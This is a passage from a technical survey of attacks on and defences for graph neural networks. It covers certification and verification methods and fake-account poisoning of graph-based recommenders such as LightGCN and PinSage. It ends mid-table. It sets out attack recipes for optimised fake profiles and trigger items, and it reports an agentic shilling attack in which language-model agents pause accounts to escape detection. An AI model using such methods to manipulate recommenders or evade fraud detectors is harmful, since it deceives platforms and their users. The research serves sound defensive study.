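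To find such attacks using gradients, they had to modify GNNGuard during the search. Its threshold blocks the gradient for links below it, and dividing by very small numbers makes the calculation unstable. They moved the threshold so that it no longer blocked the gradient and raised a small constant to avoid these divisions, then tested the resulting attacks on the unmodified defence.

GNNGuard's error of about 5% in 2026 is compatible with these results because the two studies assume different attackers. In the 2026 study, the attacker makes one change without knowing that the filter exists, and often picks a link that GNNGuard deletes. In the earlier study, the attacker knows the filter and can make many changes. Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences from the version that used a surrogate. But PR-BCD depends on gradients, and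 running it on a defended model doesn't remove the obstacles that Mujkanovic and colleagues had to work around by hand.

The 5% figure is still useful to an operator whose attackers are likely to reuse published tools. It is a poor guide to how the defence would fare against a determined attacker, because GNNGuard's code is public and an attacker could guess that some filter of this kind is in use. *GPromptShield* (2026) attributes the general weakness to defences that rely on one fixed property of false links, since an attacker can add false links that lack it. It proposes training a detector on examples of false links instead, but such a detector needs adaptive tests too.

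Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a particular model harmed it more than any attack designed for another model. SVD-GCN, for example, would have passed part of the test if the graphs designed to attack it had been left out.

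### Certificates from random sampling

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no change within a stated budget can alter a prediction. Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences they tested don't offer any.

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's single prediction with a vote over random versions of the graph. A simple form works like this:

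1. Make a copy of the graph that keeps each link with probability q and drops the rest.
2. Run the model on the copy and record the topic it predicts for the target.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and give the target the most common topic.
4. From the recorded votes, compute a lower limit p on that topic's true share of the vote, accepting a small chance of error.
5. Certify the prediction against r changed links if p − (1 − (1 − q)ʳ) > 1/2.

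Step 5 works because the attack can change only a limited share of the votes. If the clean and attacked graphs are copied with the same random choices, the two copies differ only when at least one of the r changed links survives in one of them. The chance that none survives is (1 − q)ʳ, so the attack can move the topic's share of the vote by at most 1 − (1 − q)ʳ. If the topic would still have more than half the votes after losing that much, it wins.

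Suppose the library keeps each link with a probability of 10%, and "neural networks" gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes for a paper. The true share is then at least about 89%, with a 0.1% chance that this bound is wrong. Four changed links can lower the share by at most 34 points, to 55%, so the prediction is safe against any four additions or deletions anywhere in the graph. Five changes could lower it by 41 points, to 48%, which is less than half, so the certificate covers only four. Even a unanimous vote would certify only six changes.

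The model may be less accurate because it gets only a tenth of the links at a time. If the library kept half of the links instead, a single change could move the vote by 50 points and no prediction would get a certificate. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the underlying model run once on the full graph. But the argument doesn't depend on the model's design, so it works for any GNN.

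Smoothing can also guard against poisoning, but the defender then has to train a model on every random copy. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* lists one such method for node classification, which protects against injected nodes.

### Checking every possible deletion

An exact verifier determines whether a harmful change exists for one trained model. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) introduces Roblight, a solver that avoids checking most of the possibilities one by one.

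Roblight marks every link that the attacker might change as "unknown" and computes the lowest and highest value that each number in the model could take. Suppose a model adds up the signals from a paper's neighbours and predicts class A if the total exceeds 0.5. The paper has five neighbours with signals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the attacker may delete two links. The lowest possible total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the prediction is safe. This one calculation replaces checking each way to delete up to two links separately.

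With several layers the limits become loose, because the worst case for one number may require different deletions from the worst case for another. If the limits don't settle the question, Roblight picks an unknown link near the target and splits the problem into two cases, one with the link deleted and one with it kept. It recomputes the limits in each case and continues splitting until it finds an attack or rules one out in every case. It also stores intermediate values, so each step updates only the nodes that the latest change affects.

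Lu and colleagues tested four-layer models on five graphs with 183 to 3,312 nodes, and let the attacker delete 1, 2, 5 or 10 links after training. They report that no earlier tool had worked consistently beyond three layers. For a model on Cora that sums its neighbours, the solver Roblight settled 10,826 of 10,832 cases within a limit of five minutes per case, averaging 0.2 seconds. GNNev, an earlier solver, settled 8,122, averaging 23 seconds on those. Roblight proved the prediction safe in 6,824 of the cases it settled.

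Roblight can also find the exact number of deletions that each prediction survives. The results for the same model on Cora were:

| Deletions the prediction survives | Papers |
|---|---|
| Any number | 1,447 |
| 0 | 580 |
| 1 | 349 |
| 2 | 172 |
| 3 | 94 |
| 4 to 7 | 49 |
| Not settled within ten minutes | 17 |

One well-chosen deletion can therefore flip 21% of the predictions, while 53% survive every possible set of deletions. The 53% overstates the models' robustness, because they use only incoming links and a paper without any is safe by default. Across all five graphs and three types of model, no prediction that could be flipped survived more than 11 deletions.

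In the cases Roblight settles, there is no gap between the strongest attack and the proved limit. But its tests on node classification cover only deletions, while most of the damage in earlier sections came from added links. An attacker on Cora can choose from 5,429 links to delete, but from millions of pairs of papers to link. Roblight can handle additions, but Lu and colleagues tested them only for classifying whole graphs, in collections where graphs average 18 or 33 nodes.

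### Certificates against poisoned features

Poisoning is harder to certify because each possible change to the data leads to different trained weights. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* introduces QPCert, which covers changes to node features before training, and also backdoor attacks that change the features of the target as well. It relies on a known result about very wide neural networks. As the layers get wider, a network trained with a certain loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a simpler model that classifies a node by its similarity to labelled nodes. For a two-class problem, the score of node t is

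Σ yᵢ αᵢ Q(t, i)

where i runs over the labelled nodes, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, αᵢ is a trained weight and Q(t, i) measures how similar the network considers the two nodes. The links are built into Q.

The proof has three steps. The first replaces "train the model, then predict" with a set of equations and inequalities that the optimal weights αᵢ must satisfy, so the attacker's problem no longer contains a separate training problem. The second limits how far the attacker can move each entry of Q. If every feature of nodes i and j can change by up to δ, and each node has k features, the product of their feature lists changes by at most

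δ ( ‖xᵢ‖₁ + ‖xⱼ‖₁ ) + δ²k

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x. QPCert carries this limit through the formula for Q. In the third step, a standard solver looks for the permitted values that push the target's score furthest towards the other class. If the score keeps its sign even then, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

Each labelled node adds two binary variables, which are the main source of difficulty for the solver, so QPCert suits graphs with few labelled nodes. The experiments included two-class versions of Cora-ML (1,235 nodes) and WikiCS (4,660 nodes), each with 20 labelled nodes.

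QPCert could prove some predictions safe even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node. In another test, the attacker could alter only unlabelled nodes, 10% of them on Cora-ML. A network without links doesn't use those nodes in training, so this attack can't affect it. Nearly all the GNNs still had more predictions that were both correct and provably safe than that network did, as long as δ was at most 0.1, because using links improved their accuracy by more than the attack could reduce it. On artificial graphs, adding links helped against small feature changes but hurt against larger ones.

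GraphSAGE and GIN, which both sum over neighbours in these tests, had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs. In the 2026 benchmark, however, GraphSAGE resisted changed links on the citation graphs better than the other undefended models. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to the other, but QPCert's limits may also be looser for models that sum.

The guarantee holds with certainty only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, it holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the layers get wider. It doesn't cover changed links or added nodes.

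To measure the gap, the researchers also attacked the models, using gradients that followed the effect of each feature change through training. For small δ, the attack's success nearly matched the proved limit. For larger δ, it fell short of the limit, leaving predictions that the attack couldn't flip and QPCert couldn't certify. Part of this gap comes from the second step of the proof, which limits each entry of Q separately and so allows combinations of entries that no real change in features could produce.

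## Simulated fake accounts against graph-based recommenders

A recommender ranks items instead of assigning labels, so an attacker who wants to sell a book needs the site to show it to more customers. The attacker can open fake accounts and choose what they buy or rate, which poisons the data the site uses the next time it trains its recommender.

### How LightGCN ranks items

*LightGCN* (2020) introduced the model for user-item graphs that most of the experiments below use. It has no word lists or other features. Every user and item instead starts with its own list of trained numbers, called an embedding, and each layer mixes the embeddings along the links. For user u, the next layer's embedding is

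e′(u) = Σ e(i) / √( d(u) d(i) )

where i runs over the items linked to u, and d is a node's degree. The rule for items is the same with the roles reversed. This is a GCN without its weight matrices, its non-linear function and each node's link to itself. After a few layers, LightGCN averages each node's embeddings from all layers, including the starting one. It then scores item i for user u by the inner product y(u,i) = e(u) · e(i).

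Training adjusts only the starting embeddings. It minimises a ranking loss called Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR):

L = −Σ ln [ 1 / (1 + exp( y(u,j) − y(u,i) )) ]

Here i is an item that u has interacted with, and j is one that u hasn't. If i scores 2 and j scores 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the scores are swapped, it adds 1.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, because the site just needs to rank items in the right order. In practice, a second term penalises large embeddings.

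LightGCN has no embedding for a new account until it is retrained, so fake accounts take effect through retraining. Some other recommenders can score new users immediately.

The site shows each user only the K items with the highest scores, often 10 or 20. The usual measure of an attack is therefore the hit rate, HR@K, the share of real users whose top-K list contains the target. An item can rise a long way in the rankings without reaching any of these lists. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) added fake accounts to a small film dataset and retrained LightGCN. With fake accounts at 5% of the user base, the target rose by 1,253 places on average but entered no top-20 lists. At 10% it rose by 1,375 places, and the success rate for top-20 lists was 5.5%. At 20% it rose by 1,418 places, only 43 more than at 10%, but the success rate was 97%.

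### How far one fake account reaches

Suppose every real user has bought two items, one of which is a popular item P. A fake account buys P and the target, which nobody else has bought. The shortest path from a real buyer of P to the target then has three steps: from the buyer to P, P to the fake account, and the fake account to the target.

A random walk follows one of the available links at random at each step. It goes from the buyer to P with probability 1/2. If P has nine real buyers and the fake account is the tenth, the walk goes from P to the fake account with probability 1/10. It then reaches the target with probability 1/2. The whole walk has probability 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/40.

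| Real buyers of P | Probability for each buyer | Sum over all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/40 | 0.225 |
| 99 | 1/400 | 0.248 |
| 999 | 1/4,000 | 0.250 |

When P is more popular, the attacker can influence more people but has less influence on each of them. The total influence stays just below 1/4 however popular P is.

Buying more items doesn't raise this sum much. If the fake account buys 20 popular items and the target, the sum over all buyers is about 20 × 1/2 × 1/21, or 0.48, and no number of extra items can raise it above 1/2. But ten fake accounts have roughly ten times the influence of one, as long as P has far more real buyers than fake ones. The average influence on a real user therefore depends mainly on the ratio of fake accounts to real ones, and most studies state the budget as this ratio.

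LightGCN weights such a path by the walk's probability multiplied by √( d(u) / d(t) ), where u is the user and t the target. Each path therefore has more weight when the target is unpopular, but this advantage shrinks as more fake accounts buy the target, because each purchase raises d(t). Two layers are enough for the attack to work. The fake account's embedding reaches the real user in two steps and the target in one, and the inner product of the user's and target's final embeddings then connects them.

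Retraining gives the attacker a second route. The loss now includes the fake account's purchases, so training moves the account's embedding towards both P and the target, which also draws those two closer together. Matrix factorisation, an older method equivalent to LightGCN with no layers, is exposed only to this second route, so fake accounts can affect even recommenders that don't use a graph.

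### Moving one item for one user

*On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses no fake accounts and keeps the embeddings fixed to test the first route on its own. The attacker picks a user and an item, then adds or deletes the user's links to other items one at a time, up to 60% of the user's original number of links. The attacker can't link the user directly to the item, because that would be trivial. At each step, the attacker makes the change that most raises the item's score relative to the average score of the items still ranked above it. The program computes the effect of each possible change with the same kind of shortcut as Nettack.

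The tests used 60 user-item pairs per dataset, with the items initially ranked anywhere from the top 20 to 500th. The attacker chose the changes using a surrogate LightGCN. On LastFM, a music-listening dataset, the average shift in a separately trained LightGCN was equivalent to moving an item from 100th place to 18th. On NGCF, an earlier graph-based recommender, it was equivalent to a move from 100th to 53rd. The shifts were smaller on the other two datasets, Gowalla and Yelp2018.

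These figures measure changes in rank for a single user, not hit rates across a site. The attacker would also need some way to alter that user's history.

A defence that gives less weight to links between users and items with distant embeddings reduced the LastFM shift to the equivalent of moving from 100th to 82nd. However, the attacker had planned the changes on an undefended surrogate and could have chosen items with closer embeddings. The accompanying proof guarantees little protection at the default settings. For a two-layer model and an item embedding of length 1, the bound still allows the inner product to change by up to 4.

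### Profile design as optimisation

Early attacks filled fake profiles by simple rules, such as having each fake user buy the target item and some bestsellers. Others optimised the profiles, but for recommenders that didn't use a graph. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, 2018) extended optimisation to graph-based recommenders, treating the fake users' ratings as the unknowns. The resulting attack outperformed earlier ones on these recommenders.

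Later work mostly uses purchases or clicks instead of ratings, and writes the problem on two levels:

minimise L_atk(θ\*) over the fake profiles, where θ\* minimises L_rec(θ; real and fake users)

L_rec is the site's training loss, and θ stands for the embeddings. The problem has the same form as Metattack's, except that the attacker can add accounts but can't change real users' links.

A hit rate, like a count of mistakes, has no useful gradient, so the attacker minimises a smooth substitute:

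L_atk = −Σ ln [ exp y(u,t) / Σ exp y(u,v) ]

The outer sum runs over real users u and targets t, and the inner sum runs over all items v. The loss falls when a target's score rises relative to those of the other items.

A typical attack repeats four steps:

1. Train a surrogate recommender on the real users and the current fake ones.
2. Compute how L_atk would change if each fake account were slightly more or less connected to each item.
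3. Adjust the strengths of these connections in the direction that lowers L_atk.
4. For each fake account, keep the N strongest connections as purchases and drop the rest.

### Attacking a model the attacker doesn't know

Sites rarely reveal which recommender they use. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, argue that optimised profiles fit the surrogate too closely and lose much of their effect on other models. Their method, SharpAP, adds a step after the surrogate has trained. It shifts the surrogate's embeddings a small distance ε in the direction that harms the attack most, and then computes the gradient for the profiles at that point. The problem now has three levels:

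minimise over the fake profiles: max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L_atk(θ\* + Δ)

where θ\* again comes from training on the real and fake users. Suppose one set of profiles has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate but 3.0 on a slightly different model, while another set has losses of 1.2 and 1.5. An ordinary attack prefers the first set and SharpAP the second.

Xie and colleagues support this by proving an upper bound on the attack loss on the real model. SharpAP approximately minimises this bound. The proof assumes that the real model's embeddings lie within ε of the surrogate's. That is doubtful even for two copies of the same model, because rotating all the embeddings together can move them a long way without changing any score. The case for SharpAP therefore depends on its experiments.

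In those experiments the attacker could see all the real interactions and add fake accounts equal to 1% of the real users, each with up to as many items as the average real user. The surrogate was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, and the targets were five random items. A hit meant at least one of the five appeared in a user's top 20. The table gives hit rates on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, after retraining. RevAdv is an earlier optimised attack, BPR is matrix factorisation with LightGCN's ranking loss, and SGL is a variant of LightGCN.

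| Fake profiles | WRMF | BPR | LightGCN | SGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14% | 2.94% | 4.17% | 1.71% |
| Some popular items, the rest random | 6.30% | 2.98% | 4.18% | 1.79% |
| RevAdv | 7.43% | 3.33% | 4.91% | 1.96% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | 7.83% | 4.34% | 6.42% | 2.29% |

Simple profiles had almost no effect on LightGCN. RevAdv raised its hit rate by 0.74 points, about the same as the standard deviation of the clean hit rate across runs. SharpAP raised it by 2.25 points, so profiles optimised against a model without a graph can also work against one with a graph.

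The relative gain is large, at 54%, but the absolute gain is small. If the rates hold for all 6,014 users in the dataset, 60 fake accounts caused at least one of the five films to be recommended to about 135 more people. On a dataset of Amazon book purchases with 52,643 users, the same method raised LightGCN's hit rate from 0.158% to 0.188%, so 526 fake accounts reached about 16 more users.

Unpopular items were harder to promote. On MovieLens-1M, SharpAP raised LightGCN's hit rate from 8.1% to 13.3% for targets among the most popular 20% of films, and from 0.46% to 0.88% for other targets. This matters because sellers of less popular items have more reason to cheat.

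Using LightGCN as the surrogate made RevAdv stronger against LightGCN, with a hit rate of 5.32%, and weaker against WRMF. Xie and colleagues think the profiles then fit details of LightGCN's longer paths. But with SharpAP added, the LightGCN surrogate gave a lower hit rate on LightGCN (6.08%) than the WRMF surrogate did. The published hit rates for SharpAP on WRMF and BPR are identical to four decimal places whichever surrogate the attacker used. This may be a copying error and needs checking.

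### Promoting a second item first

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to need far fewer fake accounts than 1% of a site's total, which would be 10,000 on a site with a million users. Suppose the attacker wants to promote a gardening book to science-fiction readers. Few paths in the graph connect these readers to the book, so IndirectAD looks for a "trigger item" that is easier to promote to them, perhaps a science-fiction novel. The fake accounts buy both, so that a recommender that learns people buy the two together will show the gardening book to people who like the novel.

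To choose the trigger, the attacker runs one round of profile optimisation for each candidate item and picks the one whose attack loss falls most. The main search then minimises

α × L_target + (1 − α) × L_trigger

with α = 0.5. Testing all 20,679 items in an Amazon book dataset took over three hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and preserved 95% of the hit rate.

Mao and colleagues gave the attacker half of the real users' data and WRMF as the surrogate. They tested the poisoned data on WRMF and on two autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reconstruct interaction data. None of the three is a GNN, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works on LightGCN. The same idea should work there, since accounts that buy both items create the same kind of three-step path as in the walk example, but this is an inference.

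The table shows HR@20 for one target book on WRMF. The "similar users" come from one of ten clusters with related purchases, and the "random users" are a third of all users.

| Fake accounts | Share of user base | Similar users | Random users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.14% | 0.40% |

The published rates for similar users are all multiples of 1/1,050, so the group probably had 1,050 members. If so, five fake accounts reached four people, and ten reached twelve. That is more people per account than in any of Xie and colleagues' results for the Amazon books, but the attacker could choose a group with similar tastes, and the dataset was smaller.

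The earlier attack that Mao and colleagues used for comparison had a hit rate of zero on WRMF in both groups. In a later test on the same dataset, again with random users and 0.1% fake accounts, it reached 0.31%, while IndirectAD reached 0.74%. IndirectAD's advantage is therefore real but less stark than the main comparison suggests. On MovieLens-1M, one fake account appeared to raise the hit rate from 5.8% to 6.2%, but the rate without fake accounts was 5.4% in another run, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

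### Simple profiles and repeated retraining

Li and colleagues' results look much less favourable to the attacker. They simulated a site that repeatedly retrains LightGCN. In each round, the fake accounts interact with the target, the site trains, the real users receive new recommendation lists, and simulated clicks on those lists go into the next round's data. Each fake profile contained the target and 20 popular films. They tested nine MovieLens-1M targets separately, with five runs for each.

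They measure the target's share of all places in real users' recommendation lists, minus its share in a matching run without an attack. The table gives the average gain in percentage points for unpopular, medium and popular targets.

| Fake accounts | Unpopular targets | Medium targets | Popular targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
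| 30% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Fake accounts that interacted only with the target had almost no effect at any of these levels because, as the walk example shows, an account that shares no other item with real users gives them no new path to the target.

Xie and colleagues found an effect on LightGCN with 1% fake accounts, so Li and colleagues' results don't show that it is safe until a fifth of all accounts are fake. The two studies disagree partly because they measure the effect differently. SharpAP's gain of 2.25 points in HR@20 means that about one more user in 44 had a target in their list of 20. As a share of all places in those lists, the gain is only about 0.11 points, which would look like "about 0" in Li and colleagues' results.

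Conversely, 3.5% of all places in the recommendation lists is a lot for a single item. An item can appear only once in each list, so its maximum share is 10% if lists have ten items, as in the main experiments of *CoSimRec*. With a 3.5% share, the target would then have appeared in about 35% of all lists.

The profiles also differ. Li and colleagues used the same simple recipe throughout, and the closest thing in Xie and colleagues' experiments, profiles with some popular films, also failed on MovieLens-1M at 1%. The two studies therefore agree where they overlap. (On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, simple profiles did raise LightGCN's hit rate, from 0.99% to 1.32%.)

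The walk example suggests why simple profiles work suddenly or not at all. Popular films spread the influence thinly over nearly all users, so the target's score rises by a similar small amount for most of them. Once that increase is large enough to lift the target past the last item in their lists, the target quickly goes from reaching almost nobody to reaching almost everybody. An optimised attack can instead concentrate on users whose lists the target is already close to entering. That would produce modest gains at low budgets, as Xie and colleagues found, but neither study tested this explanation.

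The third difference is feedback. Xie and colleagues retrained once and measured the result. In a loop, a target that gets into some lists can collect genuine clicks, which add new links and may lift it further. A target that never appears gets no clicks, while its competitors still do. But feedback can't be the main reason for the high threshold, because Li and colleagues retrained only once in their test on the smaller film dataset and also found little success at 10% and almost complete success at 20%. Testing optimised profiles in the loop would help separate these explanations.

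LightGCN was also much harder to manipulate in these simulations than a recommender that ranked items by recent popularity. Under popularity ranking, coordinated accounts raised the targets' share of places by 14 percentage points on MovieLens and 47 on LastFM. These runs had 40 targets among 1,000 items, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for a single target.

### Detecting fake accounts

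A site can also try to identify fake accounts and reduce their influence. GraphRfi, a graph-based recommender that predicts star ratings, does both jobs in one model. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, give its loss as

average of p(u) × (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ × average of −ln P(label of u)

The first average is over all ratings, and p(u) is the model's estimate of the probability that user u is genuine. An account with an estimated 95% probability of being fake therefore has a twentieth of the weight of an account with p(u) = 1. The second average trains the detector on accounts that the site has already labelled as genuine or fake, and λ sets the weight of this average.

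Lai and colleagues attacked GraphRfi with a method called MetaC, which assumes the attacker knows the site's data and algorithm. For every fake account and item, MetaC stores five probabilities, one for each star rating. It trains the recommender for some steps, adds up the gradients of the attack loss from those steps, and uses the sum to adjust the probabilities. Zügner and Günnemann used the same approximation on Pubmed because it takes less compute. At the end, each fake account rates the items whose ratings are most certain, giving each item its most probable rating.

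GraphRfi failed because some of its training labels were wrong. The site recognises some fake accounts before training and labels them correctly, and their estimated probability of being fake stays high. It labels the rest as genuine, and the detector learns to reproduce these labels, so the undetected accounts end up with almost the same weight as real users. MetaC achieves this even though the training loss in its search leaves the detector out. Other effective attacks should benefit from the same weakness whenever the site overlooks their accounts.

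Lai and colleagues' defence, PDR, treats the labels as uncertain. An account labelled "genuine" might start with a 10% probability of being fake. A neural network then estimates a new probability from the account's embedding. This estimate sets the weight of the account's ratings, and the starting probability shifts towards it as training continues. An account that behaves like known fakes can therefore lose its influence despite its label. Lai and colleagues report that PDR greatly reduced the effect of MetaC, did better than other defences, and works even when the site recognises only 30% of the fake accounts in advance.

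PDR still depends on fake accounts having unusual embeddings, which an attacker can avoid by copying a real user. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tested detectors that look for fakes among LightGCN's embeddings. These embeddings depend on which items an account rated and who else rated them, but not on the scores given. Changing the fake accounts' scores therefore made little difference to detection. Detection collapsed when fake accounts copied most of a real user's items, because their embeddings then lay close to that user's. Among 81 such fakes that could be matched with confidence to the user they had copied, the median overlap in items was 96%.

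A check that used the profiles directly, without LightGCN's embeddings, still separated these fakes from real users well. Its AUC, the probability that a random fake account gets a more suspicious score than a random real one, was between 0.92 and 0.97. The profiles therefore contained evidence that LightGCN's embeddings had lost. GraphRfi's embeddings do include the ratings, so copying a user's items might work less well against PDR.

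When Mao and colleagues ran an existing detector on IndirectAD's fake accounts, it consistently rated them as less suspicious than real ones. Its AUC was at most 0.22, whereas guessing would get 0.5. They took this as a sign that the detector doesn't flag the accounts, but a site that noticed the pattern could reverse the scores and get an AUC of at least 0.78. A second detector, which looks at how often pairs of items occur together, had an AUC of 0.72 when every fake account contained both the trigger and the target. When only 30% of them did, the accounts were harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.61, but the attack's hit rate also fell from 0.74% to 0.40%.

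Filtering and robust training didn't stop SharpAP either. Xie and colleagues tested three defences with LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, including one that removes suspected fake users before training. The best defence lowered the attack's HR@10 from 2.59% to 2.16%, still higher than RevAdv's 1.86% without any defence.

Accounts that work together often act at the same time, so timing can also help reveal them. In Li and colleagues' simulations, penalising items with synchronised activity reduced the targets' exposure in all six combinations of dataset and ranking method. The simulated site could measure synchronisation without error, and LightGCN wasn't among the methods tested. On a real site, the penalty would also affect items promoted by fan clubs and political campaigns, whose members coordinate openly.

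Attackers can also vary their timing. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that includes a coordinator. The coordinator monitors the recommendations its fake accounts receive and pauses some accounts when the site seems to be discounting their activity. Against graph-based recommenders, the agents look for items that connect the target to receptive users, much like P in the walk example. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attack promoted its target more strongly than earlier attacks with the same budget, and that the detectors they tested performed worse against it.

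## Recommenders that score users and items absent from training

LightGCN stores a trained embedding for each known user and item, so a fake account has no effect until the site retrains the model. Other recommenders calculate embeddings from an item's text, images or links. They can score a new item without retraining, but an attacker who changes those inputs can change the output without changing the model's weights.

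*ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first design as a look-up table that stores an embedding under each item's ID number. The second design computes the embedding when the site needs it. The two designs can overlap. A site could give a new LightGCN user a starting embedding of zeros and still compute the next layer, because the formula for that layer uses the stored embeddings of the items the user has bought, not the user's own embedding. As with GCN and GraphSAGE, what the site recomputes and when matters more than which model it uses.

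### How PinSage computes an embedding

Pinterest's users save "pins", which are images with a short text, to themed collections called boards. Ying, He and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, describe PinSage, a modified GraphSAGE that Pinterest put into service on a graph of 2 billion pins and 1 billion boards. An edge joins a pin to each board that contains it. PinSage computes a pin's embedding like this:

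1. Start with the pin's features: 4,096 numbers for the image, 256 for the text, and the logarithm of the pin's degree.
2. Simulate short random walks from the pin, and keep the T nodes that the walks visit most often as its neighbourhood.
3. Pass each neighbour's numbers through a trained layer, and average the results in proportion to the visits.
4. Join this average to the pin's own numbers, apply another trained layer, and scale the result to length 1.
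5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a second set of weights, then apply two final layers to get 1,024 numbers.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

n(u) = Σ α(v) σ( Q h(v) + q ) and h′(u) = σ( W [ h(u) ; n(u) ] + w )

where α(v) is neighbour v's share of the visits, h(u) holds the current numbers of pin u, and Q, q, W and w are trained. None of these weights belongs to a particular pin. Ying and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the boards and then computed embeddings for all 2 billion pins, including those absent from training.

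For training they used pairs of pins that a user had interacted with one after the other. For such a pair q and i, and some other pin n, the loss is

max( 0, z(q) · z(n) − z(q) · z(i) + Δ )

where z is the final embedding. The loss reaches zero once the related pin outscores the other by a margin of Δ. The site can then recommend the pins whose embeddings lie closest to one the user has just saved. In a test with 5 million candidates, PinSage ranked the right pin in its top 500 for 67% of queries. A model with only the images and text managed 27%, so the links carry a lot of the information.

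This design seems to favour an attacker who owns a new pin. Suppose a seller saves a new pin to a single board with four popular pins. Every walk from the new pin passes through that board, so at first the seller has chosen the pin's entire neighbourhood. A walk from a popular pin on 10,000 boards has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to the seller's board, so the new pin will hardly ever be among the popular pin's T most visited nodes. The seller can therefore move the new pin towards the popular ones without moving them. Moving the new pin is enough because recommendations depend on the distance between pins. The new pin's own image and text limit how far it moves. This follows from the formula, but none of the experiments below measured it on Pinterest's graph.

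### Newer models at Pinterest

*OmniSage* (Badrinath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Pinterest model that also covers users, boards and searches. The model keeps PinSage's random-walk neighbourhoods but replaces the weighted average with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. One of its training objectives pulls each embedding towards the features of the node and its neighbours, so embeddings still reflect content. Badrinath and colleagues report about 2.5% more saves across five applications.

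*PinEqualizer* (2026) lists keyword-like tokens, random walks and embeddings as other ways Pinterest finds candidates. It notes that the walks favour older pins already on many boards, which makes them a poor way to find new pins. *PinCLIP* (2026) introduces an embedding of a pin's image and text, which increased saves in all three main parts of the site when Pinterest added it to the ranking models.

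PinCLIP uses a pin's links during training, but not when it computes embeddings afterward. According to *Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), training makes the embeddings of pins saved to the same board more similar. A false save can therefore affect PinCLIP only through retraining, while a new image takes effect as soon as the site recomputes the embedding.

### Purchases added while the embeddings stay fixed

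A seller can add links without fake accounts by sending vouchers to a few existing customers. *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Wang, Liu and Shen, 2023) considers which customers should get the vouchers to put the item on as many other people's recommendation lists as possible.

The attack first drops users with a low predicted score for the target item from its objective, because a few purchases won't get the item onto their lists and their contributions add noise to the gradient. It then computes how the item's ranking would change if the link between the item and every user were slightly stronger, and picks the users with the largest gradients. It computes gradients only for links to the target item, so memory use grows with the number of users rather than with users times items.

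In the main experiments, Wang, Liu and Shen added the purchases to the graph and kept LightGCN's trained embeddings. In a separate test, they trained a new model on the altered graph. The table gives the average number of users who had an unpopular target item in their top 50, excluding those who received vouchers. The attacker could add seven purchases on Gowalla and 17 on Yelp2018, a dataset of reviews of local businesses.

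| Customers who get vouchers | Gowalla, fixed | Gowalla, retrained | Yelp2018, fixed | Yelp2018, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7 | 8.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Most active | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Highest predicted score for the item | 9.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Chosen by the masked attack | 41.4 | 23.4 | 60.6 | 23.1 |

Retraining roughly halved the attack's effect on Gowalla and cut it by more than half on Yelp2018. Random vouchers worked better after retraining, probably because retraining also adjusts the item's starting embedding, which any purchase can improve. With fixed embeddings, a purchase helps only through the graph. On Gowalla, the optimised attack reached 59 times as many users as random vouchers before retraining and fewer than three times as many after it. Even 60 users is a small fraction of the about 30,000 in each dataset.

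These are evasion attacks on known nodes, because all the users and items were in the training data. The shop could undo them by using a saved copy of the graph, if it could ignore new purchases. Detecting fake accounts wouldn't help, because the customers are real.

### Fake profiles against a fixed PinSage

Few experiments directly test attacks on inductive graph recommenders. In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained a small PinSage on film ratings and then froze its weights. Their attack, CopyAttack, copies the profiles of real users from another film site, trims them to the films around the target film, and learns from the resulting recommendations which profiles to copy next. In *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022) attacked a similar model with KGAttack,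 which builds profiles from items that share public attributes with the target, such as a director.

The table gives HR@20. The "simple profiles" contain the target item but are built without learning. CopyAttack's are complete profiles copied at random, and KGAttack's are filled with random items.

| Attack and dataset | Fake profiles | Before | Simple profiles | Optimised profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
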